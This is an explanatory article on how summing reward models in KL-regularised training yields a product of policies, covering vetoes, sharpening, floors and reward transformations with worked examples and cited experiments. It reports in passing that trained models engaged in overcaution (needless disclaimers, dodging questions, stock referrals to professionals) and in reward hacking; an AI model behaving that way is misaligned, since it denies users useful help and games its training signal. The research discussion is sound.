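# Veto, sharpening and diversity loss when language model outputs are products of experts

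## How adding up reward models multiplies policies

A product of experts is a probability distribution made by multiplying several distributions together, each raised to some exponent, and rescaling the result so that it sums to one. The name comes from Geoffrey Hinton's work on machine learning in the late 1990s. Developers often train a language model on the sum of several reward models' scores, with a penalty that holds the model near its starting point. The target distribution over answers is then the product of the distributions that training on each reward model alone would target, up to a correction for the starting point.

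Multiplying probabilities, unlike averaging them, lets one factor near zero bring the whole product near zero. Probability can also concentrate on a few answers to which no factor gives a very low value, which can make the answers less varied. The size of these effects depends on how the developers combine the scores and how strong they make the penalty.

### Answers, rewards and the penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y) over complete answers y, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

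A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r(y). Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y beats y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). An answer that scores 5 points higher therefore has a 99.3% chance of winning. Adding 10 to every answer's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

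The model as it stands before reward training is the reference policy, π_ref. Training that chases reward alone can end in high-scoring nonsense, and *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for penalising departures from the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

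where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π puts probability on answers that π_ref makes unlikely. Its weight in training is the KL coefficient, β. A smaller β lets rewards move probabilities further.

### Why a developer might add up principles

A developer may be unsure whether a model should above all promote people's welfare or avoid deceiving them. Anthropic acknowledges a more general uncertainty in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, which says that its "understanding of ethics is limited". Training on one principle alone relies entirely on that principle being right. A well-known alternative from the philosophy of moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring how good each option is according to each theory, multiplying each score by one's credence in the theory (the probability that it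 is correct), and adding up the results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applies this rule to machine learning by using the credence-weighted sum as the reward function. Developers can then inspect or reweight one principle's reward model without touching the others, and the training algorithm still gets one number per answer. But Ecoffet and Lehman stress that a sum requires a common scale. If two theories have the same stakes but one is scored in utils and the other in micro-utils, the second theory's numbers are a million times larger and will dominate the sum. They doubt that utilitarianism and deontology (ethics built on rules and duties) have a common scale at all.

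Most of the parts exist already. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to push language models towards one moral framework at a time. After utilitarian training, the model scored only 0.014 for deontology and 0.022 for virtue ethics. Training towards virtue ethics did not improve on the base model, which already leaned that way. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned a constitution into a reward with separately weighted items. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combined models of different ethical theories by expected choiceworthiness, in small experiments that left out moral dilemmas. Training on a weighted sum of separate reward models is already established for ordinary goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, list two such methods, MORLHF and MODPO.

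### The objective and its solution

For a single reward r, training seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

the average reward of the model's answers minus the penalty. The best policy has a simple closed form:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / S,

where S is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and only serves to make the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by the exponential of its reward, and rescale.

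Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves this with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter route, which *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) takes, starts by writing the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β · log exp(r(y)/β). Both terms of the objective then have the same shape and merge into one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

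The denominator inside the logarithm is S · π_opt(y). Pulling S out leaves

J(π) = β · log S − β · KL(π‖π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same distribution, so π_opt is the unique maximiser. If imperfect training produces some other policy, the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π_opt.

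The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) likewise describes this kind of training as reweighting answers that the reference model already supports.

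In a toy example, someone asks a delicate question that has only four possible answers: a comforting lie (A), the blunt truth (B), a gentle but honest reply (C) and a change of subject (D). The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.25, and β is 1. For A to D in order, a welfare reward model gives scores of 2, −3, 1 and −1, and an honesty reward model gives −3, 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials of the welfare scores are about 7.39, 0.05, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.53. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.702, 0.005, 0.258 and 0.035. This distribution is principle policy 1, where principle policy π_i is the ideal model trained on principle i's reward model alone. Principle policy 2 is the same with the probabilities of A and B swapped.

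### From a sum of rewards to a product of policies

Now let the reward be a weighted sum, r = Σ w_i · r_i. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Π exp(r_i(y)/β)^(w_i),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The closed form for each principle policy, rearranged, gives exp(r_i(y)/β) as a constant times π_i(y)/π_ref(y). Substituting, and dropping the constants, which the rescaling absorbs, one gets

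π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Π (π_i(y)/π_ref(y))^(w_i).

Each factor in the product is, up to a constant, the ratio by which training on one principle alone would have changed the answer's probability. Adding the rewards multiplies these ratios. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this identity, with weights that sum to one, to blend separately trained models without retraining. They noted that the exact rescaling constant is nearly impossible to compute for a real model, because it requires summing over every possible answer.

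Collecting the powers of the reference policy gives the form in which Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write it:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − Σw_i) · Π π_i(y)^(w_i).

When the weights sum to one, the exponent on π_ref is zero and the reference drops out of the formula, although each π_i still depends on it. The result is the weighted geometric mean of the principle policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. This is the geometric pool, which statisticians call the logarithmic opinion pool and use to merge several people's forecasts. Credences sum to one, so a developer who follows Ecoffet and Lehman's rule exactly is aiming for a geometric pool.

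Many developers, however, would add the scores with a weight of one on each. The exponent on the reference policy is then 1 − N for N reward models. Each principle policy contains the reference policy as a factor, so the product of N of them contains it N times, and the formula divides out the extra N − 1 factors. With two principles, the result, called the summed-reward policy, is π_1 · π_2/π_ref.

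Summing and averaging may look like a bookkeeping choice, but with β held fixed it changes the answer distribution a good deal. The sum of N rewards is N times their average, so the summed objective is

N · E[average reward] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = N · (E[average reward] − (β/N) · KL(π‖π_ref)).

The factor N in front does not change which policy is best, so summing N rewards is the same as averaging them and dividing β by N. Hamidieh and colleagues state more generally that scaling the combined shift away from the reference by some factor is equivalent to dividing β by that factor. Suppose β is 1, ten reward models each score one answer a single point above another, and the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. Averaging the rewards makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, while summing them makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

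Summing also makes the result depend on how many reward models the developers use for each ethical principle. If they split one principle into two near-identical reward models and give each a weight of one, the principle counts double. If the two models share the original weight instead, the geometric pool stays the same because exponents add, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows for exact copies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) deliberately allows the exponents to be any real numbers, including negative ones that invert the contribution of a reward model that points the wrong way.

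### Products as "and", mixtures as "or"

The obvious alternative is to average the policies themselves. A mixture is the weighted arithmetic mean

π_mix(y) = Σ w_i · π_i(y), with weights that sum to one.

Sampling from the mixture means picking one principle at random, with probability w_i, and answering as that principle's policy would. An answer is likely under the mixture if it is likely under at least one principle, but it is likely under a product only if its probability is reasonably high under every principle. This is why products are commonly described as "and" and mixtures as "or". The description is only approximate because both rules deal in degrees.

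The geometric pool is the distribution π that minimises Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i), and the mixture minimises Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π), as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves. The two objectives differ only in the order of the arguments, which determines which mistake is penalised most. KL(π‖π_i) is large when π puts probability on an answer that π_i makes very unlikely, so minimising the first sum keeps π away from answers that any principle policy makes improbable. KL(π_i‖π) is large when π gives too little probability to an answer that is likely under π_i, so minimising the second sum makes π cover the likely answers of every principle policy. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) likewise finds the geometric mean whenever an agent averages its KL penalties towards several neighbours.

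The rules give these results for the four answers, with equal weights of one half in the geometric pool and the mixture:

| Answer | r1 | r2 | Reference policy | Principle policy 1 | Principle policy 2 | Summed-reward policy | Geometric pool | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 0.250 | 0.702 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.141 | 0.353 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.702 | 0.045 | 0.141 | 0.353 |
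| C | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.895 | 0.632 | 0.258 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.250 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.035 |

C is a compromise answer that neither principle ranks first or strongly rejects. Each principle policy gives it a probability of about a quarter, but the geometric pool gives it 63% and the summed-reward policy 89%. Principle policy 1 puts the odds of C against A at exp(−1), or 0.37 to 1, because A is its most probable answer. Principle policy 2 puts them at exp(4), about 55 to 1, because it gives A almost no probability. The summed-reward policy multiplies these odds to get exp(3), about 20 to 1, and the geometric pool takes the square root of that, about 4.5 to 1. In the mixture, A remains more probable than C, at 35.3% against 25.8%.

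In the row for D, both principle policies give a probability of 0.035, but the geometric pool gives 0.086. The increase comes only from rescaling. The geometric means of A and B are so small that the four means add up to well under one, so making them sum to one raises all of them.

Changing the weights on the two rewards before adding them would not produce the mixture in the last column either. A and B are equally probable only if the weights are equal, and any equal positive weights make C more probable than A.

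### How closely real training follows the formula

All of this assumes that training reaches the objective's optimum. Fan points out that PPO and GRPO, the commonly used reinforcement-learning algorithms, optimise substitutes for the objective and may not reach that optimum. They also learn from sampled answers, so training may never include an answer that the reference policy almost never produces, however high its reward.

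Summing rewards and averaging them can have the same effect on training. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and standardises their rewards, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The sum of N rewards is N times their average, and standardising removes that factor of N, so both give the same result. *QA-LIGN* (2025), which grades answers with separate programs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, trains in this way. Hamidieh and colleagues saw the effect in two of their training recipes that discard the scale of the reward, where a model trained on a combined reward moved about as far from the reference as a model trained on a single one.

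Their paper also provides the most direct test of the product identity. They trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each reward and further copies on combinations of those rewards. They then compared each copy trained on a combination with the product that the formula predicts. Where the rewards came from learned reward models, the product achieved 0.78 to 1.08 times the reward gain from actual training, and it was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was in all 11 combinations. For the three combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, the paper's closest case to a clash of principles, the product's median divergence from the trained policy was still 58% of the reference model's. With DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, the product matched the reward after rescaling but was closer to the trained policy than the reference model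 was in only 13 of 32 cases. The formula therefore seems to predict fairly well the direction in which training on summed rewards moves a model, but it predicts exact probabilities much less accurately. The models were small, and nobody has shown that the fit holds at the size of commercial systems.

Part of that gap comes from the way researchers compute the product. The identity applies to whole answers, but a practical decoder multiplies the models' probabilities one token at a time and rescales at each step. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows the difference with two policies and two-token answers. Both policies give the first token a 3/8 chance of being 0 and a 5/8 chance of being 1. After a 0, both split evenly between two endings. After a 1, each gives a different ending a probability of 0.9. The geometric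 pool over whole answers gives all four answers the same probability, because the disagreement after a 1 exactly cancels the higher probability of starting with 1. The token-by-token rule gives answers starting with 1 a total probability of 5/8 instead of 1/2, because the policies agree on the first token.

A model trained on a sum of rewards for complete answers targets the product distribution over whole answers. Experiments that blend separately trained models during generation sample from a different distribution. For a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, Kurennoy and colleagues found lower bounds of 0.06 to 0.28 nats (the natural-log unit of KL divergence) on the average divergence between these two distributions, depending on the weights. For a pair of models trained on accuracy and brevity in school mathematics, the lower bounds were 0.74 to 1.64 nats.

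## Veto: how one low score removes an answer

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) gives a full account of products of experts. Each expert is a fairly simple probability model that captures one regularity in the data. In a model of English sentences, one expert could favour sentences whose tenses agree, and another those whose subject and verb agree in number. The product gives a high probability only to sentences that do both. Hinton describes an exact but very slow way to sample from the product, which is to draw a sentence from every expert independently, keep it if all the draws match, and otherwise start again. A sentence that one expert never produces is therefore never kept, however often the others produce it.

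Hinton (2013), in the university lecture *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, says that any expert in a product can veto a point by giving it zero density. In a mixture, a new expert can lower a point's density only by taking over part of the weight, so an expert with a tenth of the weight removes at most a tenth of an answer's probability. Hinton therefore warns against overconfident experts in products, and adds that experts can be vague because the product of many vague distributions can still be sharp.

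Hinton trained his experts together, so if one gave real data too little probability, the product fitted the data badly and training corrected it. A developer with one reward model per ethical principle would normally train each on its own set of comparisons. No step in that process would reveal that the honesty model is overconfident compared with the welfare model. For experts trained separately, Hinton advises raising each distribution to a fractional power before multiplying. The geometric pool does this, but the summed-reward policy gives every principle policy an exponent of one.

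### How large a gap amounts to a veto

Reward models return finite scores, so they never bring an answer's probability all the way to zero. How close they bring it depends on the gap in scores, the weight w and the KL coefficient β. By the closed form for the best policy, the odds of answer y against answer y′ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by

exp(Σ w_i · (r_i(y) − r_i(y′))/β).

If one reward model scores y lower than y′ by g points and the others score the two equally, the odds of y relative to y′ change by a factor of exp(−w · g/β).

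Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of g points means that raters prefer y′ with odds of exp(g) to 1, so the factor is those odds raised to the power −w/β. If one rater in five would choose the other answer, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is about 1.38 points. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 4 to the power −10, or roughly one in a million, so the trained policy almost never gives that answer.

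With w = 1, the gap that cuts an answer's odds a millionfold shrinks in proportion to β:

| β | Gap in points | Raters who prefer the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

Researchers do train with values of β this low. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) used 0.2. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) used 0.04 for medical and scientific questions and 0.001 for calls to software tools. But the table describes the optimum, and *RVPO* stopped training after 300 steps on the questions and about 117 on the tool calls. Training at β = 0.001 seems very unlikely to have come near the optimum.

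Training does sometimes change probabilities by a factor of about a million, though. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared trained models at a KL divergence of about 14 nats from their starting point. On geometric average, the answers such a model gives are exp(14), or about 1.2 million, times as likely as they were before training.

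Averaging ten reward models instead of summing them lowers each model's weight w from 1 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the 80/20 preference then cuts the odds by a factor of only 4.

### Soft and absolute vetoes

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of each answer changes by at most a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Summing N such rewards raises the limit to exp(N/β), which is still finite. The veto is therefore soft, because every answer that the reference policy can give stays possible. An absolute veto would need a reward of minus infinity, which in practice means a filter that discards the answer.

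An answer with a nonzero probability may still never appear in practice. If the reference policy gives an answer a probability of 10% and a reward model cuts its odds a millionfold, the trained policy produces it about once in nine million samples. A developer who tests the prompt ten thousand times will almost certainly not see it, but a service that answers a billion such prompts would produce it about a hundred times. Users can also rephrase a prompt so that the reference policy is more likely to give the unwanted answer. If the scores stay the same, the trained policy's odds of giving that answer rise by the same factor as the reference policy's odds.

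Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step of generation, which can turn a soft veto into an absolute one. If the whole millionfold cut falls on a single token, such as the first word of a compliant reply, the system will probably discard that token. Spreading the same cut evenly over 100 tokens makes each only 13% less likely, so the answer may well remain possible.

The veto also depends on an answer's score relative to the others. If a reward model gives every answer the same low score, their relative odds don't change and none is removed. This matters for prompts where every available answer breaks some principle.

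### When a high score cancels a low one

So far the other reward models have scored the two answers equally. If they score them differently, a high score can cancel a low one. A log-probability can be arbitrarily low but never above zero, because no expert can give an answer a probability above 1. A raw reward has no upper or lower limit.

In the example with four answers, the summed-reward policy gives the comforting lie (A) a probability of 4.5%. If the lie's welfare score rises from 2 to 8, its total rises to 5, compared with 2 for the gentle but honest reply (C). The summed-reward policy then gives the lie a probability of 95%, while the honesty policy alone still gives it 0.5%.

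Log-probabilities have a ceiling, but a very high score for one answer can still outweigh a veto, because the probabilities in each principle policy sum to one and raising one answer lowers the others. The welfare policy used to give C a probability of 26% and now gives it 0.09%. It cuts the odds of C against A by a factor of about 1,100, while the honesty policy cuts the odds of A against C by a factor of only 55. The welfare policy's veto of C therefore outweighs the honesty policy's veto of A.

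Wang and colleagues proposed a transformation that puts a ceiling on each reward. For every prompt they choose a reference answer, and they call another answer good if raters would prefer it to that one. They then replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

and r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding up the transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect, provided that the judgements are independent of one another for a given prompt and answer. Well above the reference, u levels off at zero. Well below it, u falls as fast as the raw reward does.

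They illustrate the difference with two answers and two properties. Raters prefer the first answer to the reference with a probability of 0.9 on both properties, and the second with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The odds are 9 and 9 for the first answer, and 9/11 and 99 for the second. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the two answers have the same total raw reward. Summing the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 against about 0.45 and favours the first answer by about 1.8 to 1 when β is 1. At β = 0.1 the ratio would be nearly 400 to 1.

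The same transformation limits how much a higher welfare score helps the comforting lie. If the reference answer scores 0 on both principles, raising the lie's welfare score from 2 to 8 adds only 0.13 to its total. The trained policy then gives the lie a probability of 7% and the gentle honest reply 77%.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, at many KL coefficients. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. An answer counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median answer on both properties. Models trained on the transformed rewards produced winning answers more often at every distance from the starting model.

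Some of that gain is unrelated to combining principles. The transformed sum's advantage was largest far from the starting model, where raw rewards encourage reward hacking, meaning high scores without better answers. But the transformed sum also did better close to the starting model, and when the researchers drew up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest total. They attribute this part of the gain to the transformed sum requiring both properties at once. Its answers tended to have two similar scores, while the raw sum more often produced one high score and one low one. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors.

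The method also needs a sensible reference answer. In a test on helpfulness alone, using one fixed reference value for all prompts gave worse results than using the raw reward. When developers combine two rewards, the references act as weights. A lower reference for one reward makes it level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

### Why sums can ignore very low scores

When reward scores are summed, a low score works as a veto as long as the other scores for that answer are not high enough to make up for it. A sum counts every point equally, wherever on the scale it falls. If ten reward models each score an answer half a point above its rival and an eleventh scores it five points below, the two answers have equal totals. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a linear sum is insensitive to critically low scores, because many slightly positive scores can outweigh them.

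When a reward is fitted to comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one of them, and is a poor measure of how bad the other is. Suppose raters compare a slightly rude reply and a recipe for poison separately with the same polite alternative, and prefer the alternative 99 times out of 100 in each case. Both answers then score 4.6 points below the alternative, so the veto is equally strong.

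Maura-Rivero and colleagues responded by reshaping the harmlessness reward so that each point below a threshold counted double and points above it counted less and less, following a logarithm. They based this on the Inada conditions from economics, under which an extra unit of a good matters enormously to someone who has none and hardly at all to someone who has plenty. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2B on the reshaped harmlessness reward plus an ordinary helpfulness reward, and a second copy on the sum of the two rewards without reshaping. A larger Gemma model then compared their answers. Leaving out ties, the copy trained on the reshaped reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Because 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, that copy won only about a third of all harmlessness comparisons.

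It is harder to tell which part of the reshaping helped. When the researchers kept the logarithm but stopped counting low scores double, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model often dodged the question. It is unclear why a weaker penalty for harm would lead to more dodging. When they dropped the logarithm but still counted low scores double, the win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Counting low scores double seems to matter more than the logarithm, but these results are for one small model.

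Montero and colleagues strengthened the veto more directly by replacing the average of the scores with a soft minimum,

−(1/k) · log(average of exp(−k · Z_i)),

where Z_i is the standardised score from reward model i. When k is close to zero, this equals the average, which corresponds to a geometric pool. As k grows, it approaches the lowest score, and no other score can then compensate for that one. They trained models on between 5 and 17 criteria per medical question and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with detailed grading criteria. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum scored 0.254 at its best checkpoint, against 0.207 for the average. By the end of training the scores were 0.217 and 0.042. Each figure is a mean over five runs, and the final scores varied a good deal between runs.

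### The widest spread has the strongest veto

Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. If two reward models have equal weights, the one whose scores vary more has the stronger veto, even if its principle is less well founded.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect for GRPO, which standardises the total reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the training signal is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no influence on training.

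The same thing happened in translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability. On average, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its outputs to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

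In *Two is better than one* (2026), a reward for the model's confidence in its own answers contributed roughly ten times as much to the training gradient as a reward for agreement between answers. Montero and colleagues found that a graded reward for correct tool calls dominated a yes-or-no reward for correct formatting, which delayed improvements in formatting.

The usual remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately within the group of sampled answers. Ichihara and colleagues do the same, and on the Japanese task the judge then preferred the trained Llama model 69% of the time. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's mean and spread once, on answers from the model before reinforcement learning. It keeps those values fixed because the spread changes quickly during training, and recomputing it would keep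 changing the scale.

Standardising scores within a group limits how strongly one low score can veto an answer. In a group of 16 answers, no score can be more than about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean, however bad the answer is. In a group of four, the limit is about 1.7. Standardising also gives a group whose answers differ only trivially in honesty the same spread of honesty scores as a group that contains a dangerous lie. It therefore treats every principle as having the same stakes on every prompt. Standardising puts the rewards on a common scale, but it doesn't resolve Ecoffet and Lehman's doubt that rival ethical theories share one. It also gives a badly trained reward model as much influence as a good one.

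### What a mistaken veto costs

One reward model's mistake is harder to offset when its score is too low than when it is too high. If one model wrongly gives a bad answer a moderately high score, low scores from the others will usually still keep that answer unlikely. But if one model wrongly gives the best answer a very low score, moderately high scores from the others will not make that answer likely.

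Suppose the honesty reward model misclassifies the gentle wording of answer C as evasion and scores it −3 instead of 1. In the summed-reward policy, C falls from 89% to 13%, and the comforting lie becomes eight times as likely, rising from 4.5% to 37%. In an equal mixture of the two principle policies, the same error halves the probability of C, from 26% to 13%. An error of this kind can never remove more than half of C's probability from the mixture, because the welfare policy contributes the other half. In the summed-reward policy, the factor by which C's probability falls grows without limit as β shrinks.

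Adding reward models makes such an error more likely. If ten reward models each wrongly reject the best answer on 5% of prompts, and their errors are independent, at least one of them does so on about 40% of prompts. The figure would be lower if their errors tended to occur together. Developers may also struggle to notice the problem, since the trained model rarely produces the rejected answer.

Harmlessness reward models already make similar mistakes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked a model trained on the plain sum what else makes up a culture besides food. It replied with pleasantries and several disclaimers, including that it was not a doctor. Wang and colleagues found that training on raw harmlessness rewards led models to keep advising people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. In both cases the reward model scored stock caution too highly, so training favored it over useful answers.

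Rules that strengthen the veto can also give an unreliable reward model more influence. Montero and colleagues flipped the yes-or-no grades on one criterion at random half the time, so that the grades carried no information. This criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight when only the lowest score counted, because random grades often produced the lowest score, and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. However, the corruption made no detectable difference to the HealthBench scores, and they tested it only on a model with 3 billion parameters.

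### Putting a floor under each factor

One way to limit the damage is to mix a little of the reference policy into each principle policy before multiplying. The developer picks a small number ε and replaces π_i with

(1 − ε) · π_i + ε · π_ref.

Dividing by π_ref gives (1 − ε) · π_i/π_ref + ε, which is never below ε. Before rescaling, one principle therefore multiplies an answer's probability by at least ε^w. With w = 1 and ε = 0.01, it can reduce that probability at most a hundredfold. We can also interpret ε as the probability that the reward model provides no useful information on this prompt, in which case the reference policy replaces it.

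The floor makes small differences between strong preferences less decisive. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reference policy gives them equal probability. One reward model prefers the first by 80 to 20, another prefers the second by 70 to 30, and both have weight one. At β = 0.1, the summed-reward policy favours the first answer by about 220 to 1, although the two preferences are similarly strong. With a floor of ε = 0.01 under both, the odds are almost even.

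But the floor weakens correct vetoes too. In the example with four answers, a floor of ε = 0.1 raises the probability of the comforting lie from 4.5% to 18% and lowers that of the gentle honest reply from 89% to 61%. For an answer that could get someone killed, even a hundredfold reduction may be far too small. The floor also doesn't limit how much a principle policy can raise an answer's probability. A long answer has a tiny probability under the reference policy, so a policy that concentrates on it can multiply that probability enormously. The log-sigmoid transformation addresses this by limiting high scores.

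Hinton built a floor of this kind into his experts. In his simplest demonstration, each expert is a mixture of a Gaussian (a bell curve) and a uniform distribution over the whole range of the data. The density is high near the centre of the bell and levels off at a small constant far from it, instead of falling towards zero, so one expert can't rule out data in another expert's region. He fitted 15 of these experts to points arranged in a grid of clusters. Each cluster ended up where the Gaussians of two experts crossed, and five unneeded experts stayed vague. Pure Gaussians could not have fitted the clusters this way, because a product of Gaussians is always another Gaussian, which has only one peak.

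With the uniform component, the product can behave like "and" or like "or". Hinton shows in the lecture that if two experts' centres are close together, the product has one sharp peak between them. If the centres are far apart, each expert contributes only its uniform component at the other's centre, so the product keeps a peak at both. For a language model, the reference policy is a better choice for this component than a uniform distribution, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

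Another way to soften a veto, besides a floor, is to use a penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens out. In his lecture, Hinton recommends such penalties for constraints that data usually satisfy but sometimes break badly. An example that breaks the constraint is still penalized, but once the violation is large, making it larger adds little to the penalty.

The floor is difficult to apply in practice because it requires a properly scaled π_i. To scale it, the developer would have to estimate the average of exp(r_i/β) over the reference policy's answers to each prompt, and at a small β a few rare, high-scoring answers dominate that average. A cruder method, which doesn't require this estimate, is to stop each score from falling more than c points below the typical score for the prompt. The reward model can then cut an answer's odds against a typical answer by at most a factor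 of exp(w · c/β).

The floor can differ between reward models. In his demonstration, Hinton included one expert that always used its Gaussian and never its uniform component, to avoid problems in sampling. A developer could likewise leave one reward model without a floor, such as the one that covers catastrophic harm, but would first have to decide which principles should be able to veto an answer.

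## Sharpening: when multiplication concentrates probability and when it does not

When a product makes some answers very unlikely, rescaling moves their probability to the answers that remain. The distribution sharpens if most of that probability goes to answers that were already the most likely. Multiplying does not always have this effect. Sharpening can come from exponents that add up to more than one, or from experts that agree on only a few answers. Only the second cause can sharpen a geometric pool, whose exponents add up to one, and the pool is often less concentrated than the policies it combines.

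The usual measure of variety is entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y).

It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it equals the logarithm of the number of answers when all are equally likely. Exponentiating it gives an effective number of answers. For the four-answer example in the first section, the values are:

| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
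| Reference policy | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Either principle policy alone | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Summed-reward policy | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Geometric pool | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| Mixture | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The summed-reward policy and the geometric pool multiply the same two principle policies and rank the four answers in the same order, but the summed-reward policy is more concentrated than either principle policy and the geometric pool is less concentrated than either. The exponents account for the whole difference because the reference policy is uniform here, which makes the summed-reward policy equal to the geometric pool squared and rescaled.

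### Exponents that sum to more than one

Gaussians show the effect of the exponents on their own. The log-density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ² is −(x − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Multiplying densities adds their logarithms, and a sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so the product is again a Gaussian. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is

Σ w_i/σ_i².

If every exponent is one, the precisions add. The product of n equal experts then has variance σ²/n, so ten of them give a bell curve about a third as wide as each expert's. If the exponents sum to one, the formula averages the precisions instead, and the product of ten equal experts has the same width as each expert.

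The summed-reward policy also divides out n − 1 copies of the reference policy. If the reference is a Gaussian with variance s², the precision becomes n/σ² − (n − 1)/s². For ten principle policies with variance 1 and a reference with variance 4, the variance is 0.13 instead of 0.10. The correction makes little difference when the reference is much broader than the principle policies.

Adding precisions is the right rule for independent measurements of one quantity, and the summed-reward formula is right for independent sources of evidence about which answer is best. Suppose π_ref describes someone's initial beliefs about the best answer, and source i alone would change those beliefs to π_i. By Bayes' rule, all the sources together would change them to π_ref · Π(π_i/π_ref), which is the summed-reward policy. The sharpening is then justified, because ten independent reasons to prefer an answer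 are stronger than one.

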